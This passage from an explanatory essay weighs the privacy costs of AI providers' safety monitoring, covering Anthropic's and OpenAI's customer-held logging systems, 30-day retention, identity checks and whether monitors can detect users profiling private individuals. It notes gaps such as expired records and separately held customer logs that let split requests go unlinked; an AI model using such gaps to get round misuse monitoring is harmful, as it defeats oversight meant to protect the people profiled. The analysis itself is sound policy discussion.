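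Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, mentions rules about who may see privileged legal material and drug-safety reports. The company worked with more than 100 customers to design a system that keeps conversations in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any alerts to the customer.

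The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations. During the transition, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications.

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August and planned to start introducing it in September. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but not what anybody wrote. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting.

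Individuals can't get these terms. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the company's consumer plans from zero retention, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports the same about consumer versions of ChatGPT.

These measures may do little to stop people from identifying private individuals. The signals Anthropic names are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, and neither company's announcement mentions someone assembling a profile of a neighbour. If a manager asked about all 12 staff in March and about 11 of them in June, a 30-day record of the first request would also have expired before the second.

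Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password is responsible, but less so when the customer's own management wants the profile. OpenAI's design has an advantage in the second case because OpenAI also gets a signal and can act on it.

Customer-held storage may also make pooling between organisations harder to detect. Both companies mention patterns across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether its system can connect requests from two customers who keep their records separately. The two hospitals had the same weakness, since each knew only about its own releases.

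### The privacy cost of remembering

A record of what people asked can cause the harm that the defence should prevent. One user's history may bring together an illness, an employer, a home town and a family quarrel. Ko and colleagues' model identified one ChatGPT user from a conversation with the names masked, and a month of conversations would contain many more clues. If the service has also checked the user's passport, the user can be identified without these clues.

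Providers can reduce this risk. By default, no one at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system flags something. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. A contractor, Persona, holds the identity documents, but Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal.

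Anthropic says it may have to hand over identity data in response to valid legal demands. Flagged conversations can be kept for more than 30 days, and nearly all flags can be false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Contractors who hold identity documents for many companies are also attractive targets. ID Tech Wire reports that the US Government Accountability Office has called the concentration of such data a systemic concern.

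Moving the records to the customer keeps them from the provider, but the customer can still read them. At the firm, the owner would have a file of everything the managers had asked, including questions about their own health or how to resign.

The first reason to accept the drawbacks of logging questions is to protect the people in the records. The managers can choose what to type, but Ann never agreed to let the assistant answer questions about her, and she won't know if two of its answers together expose her. If the assistant gives exact answers and keeps no log, the operator can't stop the second question, find out afterwards who learned what, or warn Ann. A log that software reviews and then deletes after a month is also much less dangerous than a permanent archive open to staff.

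The case against keeping a record that links requests to people is that it does certain harm for an uncertain benefit. The record covers everybody, but it is least likely to link requests from the people most determined to avoid detection. There is little evidence that monitors can recognise profiling of private people. A record under a real name may also deter someone from asking about an illness or an abusive partner, which is a loss even if nobody ever reads the record.

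Much depends on how much information the defence has to store. A shared privacy budget needs only a running total. An auditor for sums needs a list of the groups it has answered queries about, but no record of who asked or why. A session monitor needs the conversations themselves. The firm should accept the auditor's list, because it protects the staff and reveals almost nothing about the managers.

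A public chatbot is a harder case because it would be difficult, on present evidence, to justify collecting passports and storing months of conversations just to catch people who build profiles. A provider that already keeps conversations for 30 days for other reasons could also check them for profiling, with less additional loss of privacy. It should first measure, on traffic like its own, how many profiles it would catch and how many innocent users it would flag.
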